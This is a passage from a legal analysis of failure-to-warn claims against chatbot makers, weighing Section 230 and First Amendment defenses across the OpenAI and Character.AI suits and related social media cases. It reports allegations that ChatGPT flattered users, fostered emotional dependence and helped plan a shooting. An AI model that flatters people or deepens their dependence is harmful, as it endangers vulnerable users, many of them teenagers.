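*Watters v. TSR* (1990) is closer to *Garcia*. A Kentucky mother blamed *Dungeons & Dragons* for her son's suicide and argued that the publisher should have warned that the game could endanger mentally fragile players. The trial judge ruled for the publisher under the First Amendment. The Sixth Circuit affirmed under Kentucky tort law instead, finding the death too hard to foresee.

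A chatbot company can often read its users' conversations, whereas a tabletop game publisher in the 1980s never saw its customers play. Judge Conway found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty because the release of Character.AI created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control.

In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music sued Osbourne and the record company. A California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the songs did not incite imminent lawless action. It also held that the defendants owed no duty in tort. Because the parents blamed the songs themselves, *McCollum* helps a chatbot maker more against a claim over a harmful reply than against a claim over a missing warning.

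### Can the law make a company give the warning?

A warning requirement is a compelled disclosure, a legal requirement to say something. Courts usually review such requirements strictly, but they are more lenient when a business must disclose facts to its customers.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those costs in such ads. Under the test, a state may require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The interest in *Zauderer* was preventing deception, but the Ninth Circuit has since applied the test to health and safety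 disclosures.

*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits the lenient *Zauderer* test. California required licensed pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned state services and abortion was a controversial subject. But the Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible". Plaintiffs can argue that a product warning belongs in that category, while a company can answer that courts have no long history with warnings about chatbots.

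Lower courts have looked closely at the science behind health warnings:

- In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city require phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in certain ways might exceed federal exposure guidelines.
- In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the same court blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the agency that had called it a probable carcinogen.
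- In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), the Fifth Circuit blocked Texas from making pornographic websites post warnings about addiction and brain development. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in that case concerned age checks, not the warnings.
- In November 2025, a federal judge in Colorado temporarily blocked a state law that required social media companies to give young users information about the effects of social media on their health.

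Whether a warning about emotional dependence passes the lenient test depends mostly on its wording. "This chatbot is addictive and harms developing brains" would have the same problem as the Texas notice. "Some users become emotionally dependent on this chatbot" is narrower, and a company whose own research supports it could hardly call it controversial. The Raines say OpenAI should have warned that safety features become less reliable in long conversations. If true, that warning is a plain statement about how the product performs.

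A tort suit, unlike these statutes, also does not prescribe any words. That lightens the burden on speech, since the company can choose language it believes. But the company learns only from a jury, years later, whether its warning was adequate, and this uncertainty adds to the burden because the company may include too many warnings to be safe. California's strict-liability rule reduces the problem somewhat, because its knowledge requirement should defeat a claim built on seriously disputed science before a court reaches the constitutional question.

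The company has a better First Amendment argument if the warning must appear inside the conversation. Garcia told senators that the chatbot never told Sewell that it was not human or that he should talk to someone who was. Requiring a character to say this would change the output itself. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied strict review to a required disclosure because professional fundraisers had to make it during a protected appeal for donations. A notice at sign-up or a banner beside the chat avoids most of that difficulty.

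### *Walters v. OpenAI*: when warnings help the company

Chatbot makers already give some warnings, which can protect them from liability. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation in a Georgia state court. The judge granted OpenAI summary judgment, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told the journalist that it could not open his link. The judge also found that Walters had not shown fault or recoverable damages.

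A company that has used its disclaimers to defeat a libel suit will have trouble arguing that one more short notice is an intolerable burden on speech. But a disclaimer about accuracy would not address the Raines' claim, because telling users that ChatGPT makes mistakes does not warn them about emotional dependence.

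## The defenses in the OpenAI suits and in the Los Angeles social media trial

As of early December 2026, no reported ruling has decided whether Section 230 or the First Amendment bars a failure-to-warn claim against OpenAI. The company has pleaded defenses, and courts have decided some procedural motions. A Los Angeles trial tested both defenses more fully. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, and the trial judge let the verdict stand.

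### OpenAI's answer in *Raine*

In its November 25, 2025 answer to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI contended that Section 230 bars the family's claims, according to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*. OpenAI risked little by including the defense, since an answer doesn't decide any issue. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner's commentary *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that Section 230 has not played a central role in the suits against AI companies so far.

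Much of OpenAI's answer concerns the facts instead. The company blamed Adam's death on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It cited terms of use that forbid teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone from bypassing its safety measures or using it for suicide or self-harm. This argument concerns an element of the California claim, not publishing or speech. The claim covers dangers in foreseeable misuse as well as in ordinary use. A company that forbids using its chatbot for suicide or self-harm will have trouble arguing that it could not foresee such use.

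OpenAI also cited a clause in which users agree to use ChatGPT "at your sole risk" and not to treat it as their only source of facts, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Like the disclaimers in *Walters*, the clause does not address dependence.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the best-known statement in OpenAI's answer, that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI can use this statement to argue that Adam had adequate warnings or that another warning would not have saved him, but it does not support the Section 230 or First Amendment defense.

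The adequacy argument is incomplete, since a referral to a crisis line is not a warning about the chatbot, and the referrals went to Adam, not his parents. The causation argument is stronger. OpenAI says Adam told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The Raines can reply that a user who discloses such a history is exactly the person a warning should protect.

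A jury would have to read the conversations to decide between these accounts. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal.

### The coordinated California cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 California suits, including *Raine*, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. Murphy stayed every case until a coordination judge took over, and the stay ruled out "further proceedings on pleading challenges". A demurrer is a pleading challenge, so OpenAI could not have won or lost one during the stay.

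The proceeding has grown quickly since then. At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers expected about two dozen suits to become 50 or more, and the judge was still planning how to handle them (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No report up to that date describes OpenAI filing a demurrer in the coordinated cases, or Schulman hearing or deciding one.

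OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would take it outside product liability law. Social media companies won a similar argument in Los Angeles in 2023, but the judge still let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. If Schulman ruled the same way, the families would lose their strict-liability claims but keep their negligent failure-to-warn claims.

Causation will vary from family to family. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, told reporters that Mathias "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known there was a risk. A failure-to-warn plaintiff needs that kind of evidence, although a jury may discount what a grieving parent says afterward.

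### What the April order in *Lyons v. OpenAI* decided

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after talking with ChatGPT for hundreds of hours. The executor of Adams's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and that suit is one of the coordinated cases. Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court over his suicide. Her claims include failure to warn.

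OpenAI asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because of the state case. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a substantially similar state case in exceptional circumstances. Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, and wrote that OpenAI and the other defendants "repeatedly misstate the law" on that doctrine. He did not decide whether Lyons had a valid claim, or whether Section 230 or the First Amendment would defeat it, although the headline of Courthouse News' report, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, sounds like a ruling on liability.

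Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that Seeborg thought failure to warn depends on the specific risk a defendant knew about. OpenAI might have known that ChatGPT could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could lead a user to attack someone else, or the reverse. Lyons and the Adams estate may therefore need different evidence, even though they are suing over the same conversations.

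*Lyons* could also produce an early ruling on Section 230. As a federal judge in California, Seeborg must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions on the statute, while Schulman is free to disagree with them. In *Bouck*, Seeborg treated new wording from Meta's AI tool as Meta's own creation, so OpenAI would have to persuade him that a chatbot's reply is different.

### The Florida State University suit and the states' suits

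A suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University concerns a duty to warn people other than the user. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him.

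These are tort arguments. If the judge agrees that OpenAI owed no duty, the claim fails under Florida law and the court need not consider Section 230 or the First Amendment. Free speech is also in dispute. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Her best precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals let victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help murderers. A plaintiff would struggle to prove similar intent by OpenAI. The motion in her case appears to be still pending.

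The state of Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states filed suits on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that those eight mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. OpenAI has weaker defenses against this claim than against a claim that it failed to warn users, because Section 230 does not cover the company's own safety promises and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

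### The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

The Los Angeles case went to trial because the judge repeatedly refused to end it under Section 230. *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024) recounts that the negligence claim survived a demurrer because several of the plaintiffs' theories did not depend on third-party content, although some allegations could be read as attempts to hold the companies liable for publishing it. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the judge also denied summary judgment in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial. These were bellwether trials, which test a few cases to show how the rest might go.

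The jury in the first trial found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded the plaintiff millions of dollars. Both companies then asked the judge to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. According to Varona, Meta argued that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content, not to the platform itself. If so, Section 230 would protect Meta from liability for that content.

The judge denied the motions on June 9, 2026. In the passages of the order that Boies Schiller Flexner quotes, the judge cited substantial evidence that Instagram's design features harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on the platform". The judge had also repeatedly told the jurors "not to base liability on those activities for which Section 230 provided protection".

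The instruction matters because courts presume that jurors follow the judge's instructions. But it does not show how the jurors separated the effects of design from those of content, which is hard to do because an endless feed holds attention only if it has content. The judge also did not have to decide which was the real cause, because the question on a motion to set aside a verdict is whether the evidence could support the jury's finding.

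The judge drew the same line between content and design under the First Amendment. Meta relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression. The judge responded that *Moody* did not address the "very different question" of liability for harm from a platform's design features. This is a fair reading of *Moody*, but it leaves open which design features are editorial choices. An endless feed looks like a product feature, while an algorithm that selects the next video is closer to what *Moody* protected.

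Meta said it expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling. YouTube preserved its Section 230 arguments for appeal too, and the judge praised it for doing so without rearguing them. Neither the verdict nor the order binds Schulman. A published decision by a California appeals court would bind him, so the appeal could matter a great deal to the OpenAI cases.

### When the product writes the words

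Section 230 protected Meta from claims over other users' posts, so the Los Angeles plaintiff needed a cause of harm other than a post. The distinction between content and design helped her for that reason. A chatbot plaintiff needs the distinction less under Section 230, because the harmful content usually comes from the company's own model.

Families in the coordinated cases blame ChatGPT's persistent memory, constant availability, habit of prolonging conversations, human mannerisms and tendency to flatter users. Memory and availability are fairly easy to describe without quoting anything ChatGPT wrote, but flattery and mannerisms exist only in its words. A judge could hardly find that ChatGPT's flattery harmed someone without considering what it wrote, so OpenAI can argue in a First Amendment defense that a claim over flattery is a claim over speech.

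The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner expects the First Amendment to matter more than Section 230 in AI cases. It also expects failure-to-warn claims to matter more than they have in social media cases, because courts can analyze them under a familiar framework without treating every case as an attack on expression. This seems right, since a plaintiff who says that OpenAI should have disclosed ChatGPT's tendency to flatter does not have to classify flattery as design or content.

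### The Buffalo shooting cases

Plaintiffs can overcome both defenses and still lose. In May 2022 a gunman murdered ten people in Buffalo, New York, and victims sued social media companies for allegedly radicalizing him. New York's highest court dismissed the suits in November 2026. *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (Goldman, 2026) describes a badly divided court and a majority opinion of only six paragraphs.

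The majority dismissed the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit without ruling on Section 230. It held that the gunman's acts were so extraordinary that they broke the chain of causation between the platforms' design and the deaths. A lower court had dismissed the claims against Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan under Section 230, and the plaintiffs argued that the statute did not cover addictive features. The majority upheld that dismissal because the plaintiffs had not specified those features in their complaints.

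A footnote limits the ruling on causation to cases in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to harm to young users' mental health. Under that approach, Soelberg's estate would have an easier case than his mother's estate, because ChatGPT allegedly harmed him directly. The decision does not bind courts in California or Florida, but it should encourage OpenAI in the Florida State University suit. The widow can respond that ChatGPT allegedly helped plan the attack, which goes beyond showing a gunman extremist posts.

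Other limits in state tort law can end a case. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* cites *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal judge dismissed gambling-addiction claims because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. A similar rule would not block families suing over a death, but it could block claims by a user who suffered only delusions or distress.

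### Four possible warnings

The following comparison is analysis, not a report of court holdings. Suppose a chatbot maker's own tests show that some users become emotionally dependent on its product. A 15-year-old in California uses the chatbot for months, tells it about plans for self-harm, and once threatens a classmate. Someone is later hurt, and the plaintiff says one of four warnings was missing.

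| Missing warning | Section 230 defense | First Amendment defense |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at sign-up about dependence | Weak | Weak, unless the science is in dispute |
| Notice to parents | Weak for a general notice; stronger for an alert about the child | Weak for a general notice; stronger for a broad alert |
| Warning inside the conversation | Weak | Strongest of the four |
| Report to police | Strongest of the four | Fairly weak |

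The company could warn users about dependence at sign-up, using what it learned from its own tests and without reading anyone's messages. Section 230 would help only if the danger came from other people's material. The First Amendment defense is weak if the notice only reports what those tests found. The company's best response is probably to dispute causation, because many people click past sign-up notices.

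**Notice to parents.** A general notice about dependence raises the same issues when it goes to a parent. An alert that a particular child has mentioned self-harm is different, because the company would be acting on the child's own words. The company could argue that Section 230 bars a duty to send such alerts, because it would have to monitor information someone else provided. That argument is weaker if the company already scans messages for self-harm, as OpenAI allegedly did with Adam's. It is also odd to call the company the publisher of a private prompt that it does not publish to anyone.

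The company could assert the child's First Amendment right to ask questions and receive answers. This argument is serious if any sensitive subject triggers the alert, since a teenager might stop asking about sexuality or religion, but it is much less persuasive if only an explicit plan for suicide does.

Section 230 does little for the company when the warning would appear inside the conversation, because the company's own model writes the text around it. The company also cannot easily object to monitoring, since the model has to process every message to reply. The First Amendment defense is strongest for this kind of warning because it would change the output itself, unlike a banner beside the chat. Evidence that the chatbot already interrupts conversations to direct users to help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam, would weaken that defense.

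**Report to police.** The company would usually know about the threat only because the user typed it, so Section 230 is a stronger defense here than against a claim that the company should have warned about the product. The plaintiff can again answer that the company never published the threat. The defense also weakens once someone outside the service tells the company about the danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, and a judge ordered the account to stay locked until a May hearing. A company that received such a complaint and did nothing would be in much the same position as the website owner in *Internet Brands*.

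The First Amendment defense is fairly weak against a duty to report because reporting would not change any output, and the report would go only to the authorities. The company could argue that users will write less freely if it may report them, and that argument has some force if the duty covers vague or fictional threats. But the plaintiff's main difficulty would be tort law, because she would need an exception like the one in *Tarasoff*.
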